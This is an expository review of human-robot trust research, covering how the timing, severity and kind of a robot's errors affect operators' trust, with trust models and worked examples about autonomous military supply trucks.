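Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) varied the timing of a home robot's errors in *The impact of peoples' personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*. They analysed responses from 154 people who worked through an interactive online story in which the robot carried out ten tasks. It always got the middle four right. In the first three and last three, it could make severe errors, such as putting a phone in the toaster, or trivial ones, such as bringing an orange instead of coffee. One group saw severe errors first and trivial ones last, and another saw the reverse order. The story ended with a kitchen fire. Participants could leave it to the robot, tackle it with the robot, tackle it alone, or get out and call the fire brigade.

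More people left the fire to the robot when the severe errors came last, which suggests that early errors damaged trust more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest result concerned severity, as most people who saw severe errors at both the start and the end refused to trust the robot with the fire.

The same team, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, then ran a much longer study with a real robot, reported in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*. Six people visited a house twice a week for three weeks, and a 140-kilogram robot there served drinks, played games and made restaurant bookings. It also made two severe errors, revealing a participant's private information to a visitor and apparently leaving the gas on. Three participants experienced these errors on the first day and the other three on the last. At the end, an alarm and a red light simulated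 a fire in the garage. Of the three who had experienced the errors late, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to tackle it with the robot. None of the three who had experienced them early trusted the robot to help.

With six people, this could easily be chance. Even if timing made no difference, there would be a one in five chance that both people who left the fire to the robot were in the late-error group. The choices suggest that early errors did more harm, but the questionnaire ratings suggest the opposite. The people who left the fire to the robot after late errors rated its reliability 4.17 out of 7 on average, while those who called the fire brigade after early errors rated it 6.17.

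In *A matter of consequences* (2023), Rossi and colleagues combined the two studies and concluded that errors had the greatest impact when they were severe and came at the beginning. Their evidence about timing was a non-significant tendency among 154 people and the choices of six people.

### Evidence that late failures cost more

In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence* (2024), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues kept the robot's performance the same and changed only the order of the videos that participants watched. They analysed the ratings of 53 people who watched six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. One group saw the failures first and the successes last, a second saw the reverse, and a third saw the failures in the middle. After a short memory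 game, included to separate the videos from the final survey, participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

Average trust was 2.59 when the failures came last, 3.68 when they came first and 3.65 when they came in the middle. Failures at the start lowered trust no more than failures in the middle, so the experiment showed no primacy effect.

After each video, participants had also rated how competently the robot did the task. These ratings averaged 3.46 in the group that saw the failures first, 3.73 in the group that saw them in the middle and 3.61 in the group that saw them last, and the differences were not significant. In the final survey, however, the group that saw the failures last rated the robot's competence at only 2.18, while the other two groups stayed close to their earlier averages.

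Luebbers and colleagues call this a bias because the robot did equally well in every order, but the order is also informative. Someone who watches a robot go from success to partial success to failure can reasonably conclude that it is getting worse and will probably fail next time. That matters here because one of the trust questions was whether the robot "will perform its tasks successfully". If a supply truck fails on Thursday and Friday after three good days, it may have a dirty sensor, or rain may have turned the track to mud. A crew that gives extra weight to those two days could be better calibrated for Saturday than one that relies on the week's average.

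An experiment with a single error avoids this problem, because one mistake doesn't form a trend. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people checked an image classifier's labels for 14 pictures. They imagined being either military operators or moderators protecting children on social media. For most of them, the classifier made one false alarm, labelling something harmless as a threat, and this came first, last or at a random point. Other people had already rated the possible mistakes as severe or mild. Participants learned the correct label after each picture and rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

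| Position of the error | Trust, severe-error groups | Trust, mild-error groups |
|---|---|---|
| First picture | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last picture | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error (comparison groups) | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A mild error made almost no difference to trust, wherever it came. Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last picture, but only 0.26 points lower than after a severe error on the first, and Freel and colleagues don't report that difference as significant. Chance can produce differences of this kind, since the averages of the two comparison groups, which saw no errors, differ by 0.14. All the significant differences the researchers report between individual groups are between a severe error at the end of the military scenario and either mild errors or none.

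A severe early error also seems to have had a lasting effect, since trust was still 0.42 points below the comparison group's after thirteen correct labels. One participant wrote that those correct labels didn't "mean anything" because the classifier had proved capable of substantial mistakes.

### How the time of rating changes the answer

Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. An early failure lowers several real-time ratings, but trust has time to recover before the post-run rating. A late failure lowers only the last few real-time ratings, but it is still recent when operators give the post-run rating.

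The two trust models introduced earlier can show how large this difference might be. Suppose an operator watches a truck complete nine of ten runs, failing either the first or the last. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, so a failure in the time-series model immediately lowers trust by two points out of ten.

| Model and measure | Failure on run 1 | Failure on run 10 |
|---|---|---|
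| Beta model: average trust over the ten runs (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Beta model: trust after run 10 (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Time-series model: average loss over the ten runs (points) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Time-series model: loss remaining after run 10 (points) | 0.02 | 2.00 |

In the Beta model, a failure lowers average trust during the runs more if it comes early, but its timing does not affect the final rating. In the time-series model, an early failure lowers the average two and a half times as much as a late one, but a late failure lowers the final rating a hundred times as much as an early one. An operator who follows the same rule throughout could therefore appear to lose more trust after early failures in an experiment that measures average trust, and after late failures in one that measures the final rating.

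Several of the findings fit this explanation. Desai and colleagues found that early drops in reliability lowered trust in real-time ratings, but the effect did not show up in post-run ratings. Luebbers and Freel and their colleagues measured trust only at the end and found it lowest after late failures. Mason and colleagues had twelve people drive a small robot through a maze of arrows taped to the floor while the robot suggested directions. Its advice was good on the first and last of four runs and poor on the two in between. Average trust fell and then recovered, but the changes were not statistically significant. Several people gave the first run a perfect 10, but nobody gave the last run that score.

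Luebbers and colleagues collected ratings during the session, after each video, but these don't test the explanation. Each rating covered the robot's competence in one video, whereas a real-time trust rating covers the robot as a whole. People who judge each video on its own will give similar average ratings regardless of the videos' order, even if their trust changes along the way.

Other results don't fit. Luebbers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a frisbee player demonstrate skills from worst to best or from best to worst. Those who judged the player once, at the end, were influenced more by what they had seen first, but this effect disappeared when people judged each skill separately. A single rating at the end can therefore give more weight to early events. In Manzey and colleagues' space-capsule experiment, students who started with a wrong diagnosis still trusted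 the aid less after about fifteen correct ones. The time-series model with these values would predict almost no remaining loss by then. In Rossi and colleagues' two studies, people made the choice about the fire at the end, yet their choices were weak evidence that early errors reduce trust more.

### Differences that remain

The experiments also differ in what participants could do about a failure. Luebbers and colleagues' participants could only watch videos, so those who saw early failures always saw the later successes. Participants on the slalom course could turn the autonomy off and miss some of its good driving. Desai and colleagues found in 2012 that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Luebbers's participants had no such actions to take, so the late effect may differ in size for operators.

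Severity also matters. Freel and colleagues found an effect of timing only for severe errors, and Rossi and colleagues' claim about early errors also concerns severe ones. The wrong turns on the slalom course brought penalties but resembled everyday navigation faults. By analogy, a needless stop for grass might barely affect an end-of-week rating whichever day it happened, while a near miss with a soldier might lower that rating even if it happened on Monday. Nobody has tested this by varying both the severity and timing of errors while people drive a robot.

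Most of the evidence also comes from single sessions. Freel and colleagues' study took participants about 14 minutes on average, including the questionnaires. But between Monday and Friday, a crew sleeps, talks about the truck and forgets some of what happened. Only Rossi and colleagues' six visitors had days between their encounters with the robot, and they are too few to show how the effect of an early failure fades over that time.

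### A first week with a new vehicle

A commander can expect a failure on the first day to lower the crew's trust quickly. If the crew keeps using the truck and it performs well, much of that trust will probably return, though perhaps not all of it. The evidence doesn't support either ignoring the first day or treating it as decisive. A crew that reports high trust on Friday may have had several days of low trust earlier in the week, when they may have driven by hand or watched the truck more closely than necessary.

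End-of-week ratings are also a poor way to compare crews. Suppose two crews each have a truck that completes nine of ten runs on similar ground, but one truck fails on Monday and the other on Friday. The crew with the Friday failure may well report less trust that evening, although both trucks have been equally reliable. Short ratings after each run, kept with a record of the ground and the result, would show whether the crews really differ and whether a low Friday rating reflects one bad run or a truck that has been getting worse.

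Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot could schedule tasks it is likely to fail away from the beginning and end of its work, and could keep working after a failure to soften the impression. They also suggest making failures more prominent when people trust a robot too much. Freel and colleagues warn that a system that ends "on a high note" could gain trust it has not earned. An easy gravel run on Friday afternoon might raise the crew's rating without making the truck any better in mud. If the crew already overtrusts the truck in mud, the calibration gap would grow.

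None of these researchers combined a real vehicle used for at least a week, the same failure on either the first or the last day, and both real-time and post-run ratings from enough operators to compare the results. They also did not establish which kind of rating better predicts whether a crew will use the vehicle again. In Rossi and colleagues' three-week study, the participants who trusted the robot to handle the fire were the ones who rated it as less reliable.

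## Why can one early failure end a vehicle's use?

Researchers offer three main explanations for why an early failure can end a machine's use. The operator may have seen too little good performance to outweigh the failure. The operator may also stop using the machine and so never see it do better. If a crew leaves its truck parked after a bad first day, for example, the crew's low opinion of the truck may last. Or the operator may have expected perfection and take a single error as proof that the machine doesn't work.

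### Too little experience to absorb a failure

The Beta model illustrates the first explanation. It keeps running totals of a person's good and bad experience with a robot. Suppose an operator starts with totals of 60 good and 20 bad, which gives a trust level of 0.75. Each success adds 20 to the good total, and each failure adds 50 to the bad total. The truck completes nine of ten runs.

| Trust | Failure on run 1 | Failure on run 10 |
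|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After run 1 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| After run 2 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| After run 9 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| After run 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The same failure lowers the operator's trust by 0.29 on the first run but by only 0.15 on the last, when the operator has nine successes to weigh against it.

A large drop in trust after one failure can be reasonable. Suppose half of all new trucks complete 95 per cent of their runs, and the other half are defective and complete 55 per cent. An operator who doesn't know which kind has arrived should expect a 75 per cent chance of success on the first run. If that run fails, the truck is nine times as likely to be defective as sound, and the chance of success on the next run falls to 59 per cent. If the failure comes after nine successes, the truck is very likely sound, and the chance of success on the next run is about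 93 per cent.

In the drone experiment, most people's trust settled early, which fits this explanation. However, Guo and Yang did not compare how much trust dropped when the same failure came early and when it came late.

Other experiments suggest that people respond too little to evidence about a machine. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel and image questions. They changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Those who were more confident that the system would be right were also more likely to let it decide.

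People must also be able to recognise a failure for it to affect their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser. They adjusted their reliance only when they learned the correct answers. When they didn't learn them, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. Operators can see the mistake when a truck halts in front of tall grass, but they may not notice when it passes too close to a ditch at night.

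This explanation fits worst with results from aids that start badly and improve. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent over 300 trials. Trust kept falling, even once the aid was always right, according to Dalhousie University's *Most people dont trust automation*, whereas the Beta model predicts that it would eventually rise. In a further experiment, where the aid started at 70 per cent, trust did rise.

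In the Dalhousie account, the first encounters seem to have had a lasting effect. People may have learned to disregard the advice, but their performance improved as the aid did, so they were probably still using it. Holland and colleagues therefore measured use directly. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Trust stayed flat whether the aid was improving or getting worse, while use tended to follow its reliability. The two groups' trends in use differed significantly, though neither trend was significant on its own.

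Trust may not have recovered because participants lacked feedback; Holland and colleagues suspect they couldn't tell how well they were doing. But in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback, and the aid's initial reliability still affected their trust while later changes did not. A poor start can therefore depress trust for longer than a simple tally predicts. It doesn't necessarily stop people from using the aid, at least when its advice appears on the screen whether they want it or not.

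### Stopping use and the hot stove effect

An operator can avoid a truck more easily than advice on a screen. Suppose the operator in the table stops using the truck once trust falls below 0.5. If the failure comes first, trust drops to 0.46, and the operator quits without seeing the nine successes that would have followed. One success would have brought trust back to 0.53. If the failure comes late, trust stays well above 0.5.

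Suppose that many crews follow this rule and all receive trucks that complete 90 per cent of their runs. One crew in ten would quit after the first run, and about 15 per cent in total would eventually quit, even though their trucks were no worse than the others. A crew that overestimated its truck would keep using it and discover the mistake, but the crews that had quit would learn nothing more about theirs.

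Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They show that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that initially look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and new options, and a self-driving truck is both. Manual driving avoids this problem because a crew will drive again after a bad day at the wheel.

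Operators can show this effect even when they reason well. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review of this research, explains that even a rational algorithm can have the same bias if its choices determine what it observes. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use an option less, without quitting altogether, when they think badly of it. A crew that sends its truck out once a week instead of daily still corrects its low opinion, but slowly.

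In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan apply similar reasoning to a person who supervises a machine. In their mathematical model, the machine recommends whether to act, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and the supervisor can overrule it. Supervisors find out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. Under some conditions, they never learn whether the machine is better than they are, and they keep overruling it occasionally, without end. They can also end up wrongly believing that the machine is better, so missing evidence doesn't always produce undertrust. A convoy crew has a similar problem, because when a soldier drives the truck around a bend by hand, nobody learns whether the truck could have managed it.

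The best experimental test, reported in *Why So Cynical?*, concerns trust between people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. Some learned how every stranger would have behaved, some learned this only about those they had trusted, and others learned nothing. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned about everyone became less cynical than the other two groups, as the hot stove effect predicts.

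No comparable test with a vehicle seems to exist. Such a test would let two groups of operators stop using the same truck after a failure, but only one group would keep seeing how it performed. Existing studies mostly show that trust recovers when people keep seeing a machine work. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, 20 people experienced failures early in a drive. Their trust fell after the first failure, but it was already rising ten seconds after the second one ended and kept rising as the car drove on. In Robinette and colleagues' evacuation experiments, people who declined the robot's help after it failed had no chance to see it succeed, but the experiments ended too soon to show whether their low opinion would have lasted.

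### Trust compared with confidence in one's own driving

The limit of 0.5 in the example is arbitrary. Lee and Moray (1994) proposed a rule, drawn from their later pasteurisation experiments, that could replace it. Under this rule, people use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job, and otherwise work manually.

If trust and self-confidence are on the same scale, the rule predicts that the same failure will affect two drivers differently. After a failed first run, both drivers' trust in the truck is 0.46. A new driver whose self-confidence is 0.40 keeps using the autonomy, and their trust rises to 0.77 after nine successes. An experienced driver whose self-confidence is 0.60 turns it off, so their trust stays at 0.46. The best drivers in a unit may therefore stop using the autonomy earliest and take longest to find out if they were wrong.

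The evidence for the rule is mixed. Holland and colleagues found that use of the aid changed while trust and self-confidence stayed roughly constant, so a simple comparison of the two can't explain the change. They also cite research in which more confident people matched their trust more closely to the automation's reliability. Confidence might make an operator quicker to switch to manual control and also better at judging the machine.

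*The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process*, an Australian defence study by Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, examined these switches in a simulated ground vehicle. Its 11 participants had to find supply drops on a fictional island while monitoring a vehicle that followed a fixed route. At 12 places, rough ground or an obstruction made the vehicle stop or veer off course. Participants then had to decide whether to take remote control, drive past the problem and hand control back. A hidden person, trained to behave like a robot, was actually driving the vehicle.

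The vehicle could refuse to take control back, for instance because the participant had not yet cleared the obstacle. Most refusals came between 5 and 20 minutes into trials of about 40 minutes. Participants took them as a sign that the vehicle couldn't cope. Those who met many refusals early drove manually for longer and were still guessing at the vehicle's abilities late in the trial. One described learning by "trial and error" to hand over control only once the road was straight.

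That habit could produce a mild hot stove effect. An operator who hands over only on straight roads can't learn that the vehicle can take bends. However, Nguyen and colleagues didn't test for this, and their participants kept returning control to the vehicle until the refusals stopped. The participants were also volunteers with driving licences, and the researchers didn't assign them to receive many or few refusals. Someone who misjudged when the vehicle was ready would have received more refusals and might have driven manually for longer anyway. The study's account of how early setbacks prolong manual driving is plausible, but a sample of 11 people is too small to establish it.

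### Expecting a machine to be perfect

The third explanation concerns what operators believe before the first run. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

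Dzindolet and colleagues attributed such reactions to a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will perform without error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* explains that later researchers divided this schema into two beliefs, one that automation performs very well and the other that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. A soldier can therefore expect a truck to perform very well and still forgive a needless stop. A soldier who thinks a truck must be broken if it stops for grass is more likely to give up on it.

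In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, on the decision to abandon a machine. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to predict how well business students had done. One group made 15 predictions and learned the correct results. A second saw a statistical model's predictions and the results, a third made predictions and saw the model's as well as the results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

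In all five of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm predicted better than people did. But participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. They compare a driver who shrugs off a slow route taken on a hunch with one who hesitates to use satellite navigation again after it makes the same error.

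These experiments don't isolate the effect of a first failure, because participants saw 15 predictions of varying accuracy before they chose. Their choice also applied to all ten remaining predictions, whereas a vehicle's crew may be able to decide again each morning. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* presents evidence that this difference matters. In records of 221,000 insulin doses, patients used a dosing algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this decrease was smaller than the increase after they made a mistake themselves. In a laboratory experiment, people reacted more strongly to the algorithm's mistakes than to their own when they made a single choice, but the reverse was true when they chose repeatedly.

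### Do people judge machines more harshly than other people?

Some researchers have found that people are less forgiving of machines than of other people. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol asked people to forecast the scheduling of hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. After bad advice, participants were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one, according to Process Online's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016). In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithms that had erred because they believed that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes. They also found that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn could reduce this aversion. A crew might give a truck another chance if it knew that engineers had corrected the fault.

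Other experiments found no difference in how readily people forgive machines and humans. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, had people assess simulated medical X-rays with support from what they believed was an AI system, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Trust fell and recovered similarly for all three. People trusted the expert more than the AI throughout, the opposite of what we would expect if they assumed machines were perfect. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* found the same preference in a loan task, where average trust was 84.7 for human support and 76.4 for AI.

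Whether a mistake is blatant may matter more than whether an algorithm or a person made it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, and had much the same effect when a human adviser made them. To a soldier standing nearby, a vehicle that stops for grass has made a blatant mistake.

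People can also prefer algorithms before they have seen any errors. Logg, Minson and Moore found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimates about a picture and forecasts of songs' popularity. This can be consistent with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants turned away from the model after watching it perform. New operators may at first trust a truck more than they would trust a new driver, so they would have more trust to lose if it made an error on the first day.

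Recent reviews don't find that people are averse to machines in general. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* reports a meta-analysis of many studies, which found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise preferred humans. Hauling water needs no personal treatment, so a crew's view of the truck should depend mostly on how capable it seems, and an early failure directly damages that impression. An earlier review by Burton and colleagues, summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), gives five causes of algorithm aversion, including false expectations and a lack of perceived control.

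The most studied remedy is to give people some control over the algorithm. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, a follow-up by the same team that ran the original experiments, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly, and they forecast better as a result. By analogy, a crew might keep using a truck if they could adjust its speed or its distance from obstacles. But in Kilburn and Jackson's *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (2025), letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns use and the second concerns trust. Neither study involved a vehicle, where a badly chosen adjustment could itself cause an accident.

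### When stopping early is reasonable

Giving up on a machine after one failure is a mistake only if the machine was worth using. Let G be what a successful autonomous run gains compared with driving by hand, and L what a failed one loses. The autonomy is worth using on average if the truck's reliability exceeds

L / (L + G)

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the truck is worth using only if it completes more than half of its runs. If a failure does three times as much harm, the truck must complete more than 75 per cent, and if it does 999 times as much, more than 99.9 per cent. A needless stop in a safe area may be close to the first case, while leaving a lane that engineers have cleared of mines is close to the last. A crew would need to see about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the truck fails less than once in a thousand runs, and a crew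 that has just seen it leave the lane has good reason to stop using it at once.

The value of G depends on the manual alternative. On a quiet road with rested drivers, autonomy adds little, so a crew loses little by parking an unreliable truck. Where ambushes are likely, every manual run puts a soldier at risk, so the same crew should tolerate more needless stops. Some machines are also too unreliable to help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an automated aid with a reliability below about 70 to 75 per cent can leave people worse off than no aid. That range is for decision aids, and a truck's limit would depend on its task.

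The formula covers only the next run, but a run also gives the crew information that it can use later. A few more trials to find out whether a first failure was bad luck can be worthwhile for a crew with 200 deliveries ahead, but not for one with two left. Denrell and March point out that people who react more slowly to bad results are less likely to reject a good option too soon, but more likely to persist with a poor one. Where failures are dangerous, the crew can reduce the risk by moving the trials to a fenced yard or an empty track. It could also drive by hand while the software runs in the background and records where it would have stopped or turned. This record would provide some of the missing evidence, but it could not show how the truck would have handled the consequences of its own stops and turns.

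## Which errors damage trust most?

The Beta model weights every failure equally, but crews probably don't. They may tolerate a truck that stops for tall grass but refuse to stand near one that has swerved towards a soldier. Nobody appears to have ranked a supply truck's errors by how much they reduce trust. Experiments with other robots suggest that people mind an error most when it leaves the job undone or causes widespread damage, and that what they think caused it affects how far the distrust spreads.

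### Slips, freezes and wrong choices

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrows three categories from research on human error. In a slip, the robot has the right plan but carries it out badly, as when a supply truck's wheels spin on a wet slope. In a lapse, it starts correctly and then stalls, as when the truck halts for no visible reason. In a mistake, it carries out the wrong plan smoothly, as when the truck drives down the wrong track.

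The researchers registered their hypotheses and main tests in advance. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to +5 by counting this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure followed at once by a success. The table shows how much the average score changed after that video.

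| Failure in the first video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushes the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: freezes for 15 seconds and gives up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: puts a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: puts a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Wrong choices did the least damage, but the evidence that the five failures differed is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). The flask result also partly reflects a misunderstanding, since 42 per cent of viewers counted that video as a success although the bottle was still on the table. Other viewers gave the robot partial credit. One who had watched it bin the stapler believed in its abilities but doubted it would pick up the right item.

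A truck that delivers water to the wrong platoon has shown that it can drive, but its mistake may do far more harm than a breakdown at the depot. With two dollars at stake, the bets measured whether people expected the robot arm to succeed, not whether they would rely on it when someone could be hurt.

Perceived reliability recovered quickly. A success alone raised the score by 1.31, and a failure followed immediately by a success raised it by about as much. After two more successful videos, 95 per cent of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower, at 3.88 against 4.58 for everyone else. But they had also seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure itself.

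### Unfinished work and repeated errors

In an experiment with a robot in the same room, participants ranked the errors differently. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to pick up a piece because its gripper hadn't fully closed and carried on as if it held the piece. Participants who saw all three failures rated freezing the least severe, and their severity ratings for the other two did not differ significantly.

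The two results are compatible if people care mainly about whether the job gets done. The arm in the videos froze and then returned to its resting position without moving the bottle, whereas the puzzle robot froze and then placed its piece. One participant described the puzzle robot's pause as "processing time". In the videos, a freeze followed by a success also did no measurable harm to trust. A crew may therefore forgive a truck that halts at tall grass for 15 seconds and drives on, but not one that waits until a soldier climbs down. The wrong choices also had different consequences. The stapler in the bin did not obstruct anyone, but a misplaced triangle blocked a later piece and made at least one participant wonder whether they had misread the puzzle.

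Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether it is worse for a robot to fail in several ways than to repeat one error. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw three different failures. Across both groups, average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. After that, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.36). Participants who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second one, but this difference had disappeared by the third. The abstract's claim that repeats of one failure reduced trust less is stronger than these results support. Only six people were assigned to repeats of each failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

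The researchers' explanation is still plausible. People may trace a repeated failure to one faulty part but take varied failures as a sign that the whole machine is unsound. If a truck stops three times for grass, its crew knows the weakness and can plan routes that avoid grass. If it stops for grass, then drifts out of its lane, then loses track of its position, the crew can't tell what will go wrong next. It could therefore be good calibration to trust a machine less after varied failures than after the same number of repeated ones.

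Trust after a failure was lower when the previous failure had been mild than when it had been severe, perhaps because a mild failure leads people to expect only mild ones. This comparison depends on treating every freeze as mild and the other two failures as severe.

### Wide damage and danger to people

Severity can change what people are willing to do for a robot. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues had an industrial robot pack groceries for 64 people, one at a time. It failed on three of eleven items. In one failure, it threw a foam potato past the participant's shoulder or swung a cereal box close to them. In another, it crushed a bag of crisps or knocked the whole grocery bag to the floor. In the third, it failed to grip a cereal box, and the researchers recorded whether the participant helped.

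Twenty-six of the 32 people given the chance to help before seeing the other failures did so, compared with 19 of the 32 given it afterwards (p = 0.0497 on a one-sided test). The second group had also been with the robot for longer, so boredom may explain part of the difference. Still, many people were visibly frightened. The thrown potato or swinging arm made 53 of the 64 move away, and one participant was wary of coming within the robot's reach and "ready to dodge any more projectiles".

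Wider damage lowered some ratings. On ten-point scales, people who had seen the grocery bag fall rated the robot's predictability at 5.41 on average, compared with 6.44 for those who had seen only the crisps crushed. They rated how far they could count on it to do its job at 5.31, compared with 6.52. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the robot overall. A commander who asked a crew only about overall trust could miss a loss of confidence that more specific questions would reveal. Morales and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory because they compared many answers across small groups.

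The little evidence on robots that move around people is consistent with this. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Garcia and others in which a robot lost more trust by intruding on someone's personal space than by stopping abruptly or taking a corner badly. A truck that passes too close to a soldier may therefore lose more trust than one that stops needlessly, even if neither causes any harm. Soldiers may also be less willing to approach that truck to free it when it gets stuck.

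### An error in a simulated squad

A US Army study, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), tested a robot's errors in a setting closer to military work. It simulated an infantry squad that included a small ground robot, the Autonomous Squad Member. Participants monitored the squad as it crossed a training area and also watched the surroundings for targets. For each participant, the researchers varied whether the robot made errors and how much it disclosed about its reasoning. The robot always displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcomes it expected. In some trials, it also displayed the logic behind its decisions.

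The soldiers in the simulation always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misread events and did the wrong thing. After seeing an error, participants kept rating the robot as less reliable even when it made no more errors. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that these ratings rose slowly as long as the robot kept performing correctly. Participants' confidence in their own ratings stayed lower for the rest of the trials. Similar doubt about their own judgement could make a truck's crew hesitate to rely on it even where they think it is reliable.

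The additional reasoning did not prevent this loss, and it increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither the errors nor the extra information measurably changed participants' workload, awareness of the situation or success at spotting targets. Wright and colleagues concluded that a robot's reliability may affect people's view of it more than its transparency does.

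Trust recovered more slowly in the Army study than in the bottle videos, perhaps because the tasks differed. Someone who has watched an arm bin the same bottle twice has good reason to expect a third success. A squad robot meets different events along its route, so a correct response to one is weaker evidence about the next. A supply truck is more like the arm if it drives the same route every day, and more like the squad robot if it goes somewhere new each day. Participants in the Army study also watched without being able to take over from the robot, and its errors didn't put them in danger.

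### False alarms and misses

A truck can raise a false alarm by stopping for nothing, or miss an obstacle by failing to stop for it. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. The software estimates how likely it is that something ahead is solid, and stops the truck if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents some needless stops but lets the truck drive into more obstacles. Better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error.

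Suppose a truck meets something on the track 1,000 times, and it is grass in 980 cases and a real obstacle in 20. The figures below are also hypothetical.

| Threshold | Obstacles it stops for | Misses | Needless stops | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 98 | 90.1% |
| High | 16 | 4 | 14 | 98.2% |

The high threshold gives better overall reliability, although the truck hits four times as many obstacles. It avoids 84 needless stops but causes three more collisions, or 28 stops avoided per extra collision. If each needless stop causes a 20-minute delay, the high threshold is worthwhile only if a collision does less harm than a delay of about nine hours. That might be true of hitting a fallen branch, but not of hitting a soldier.

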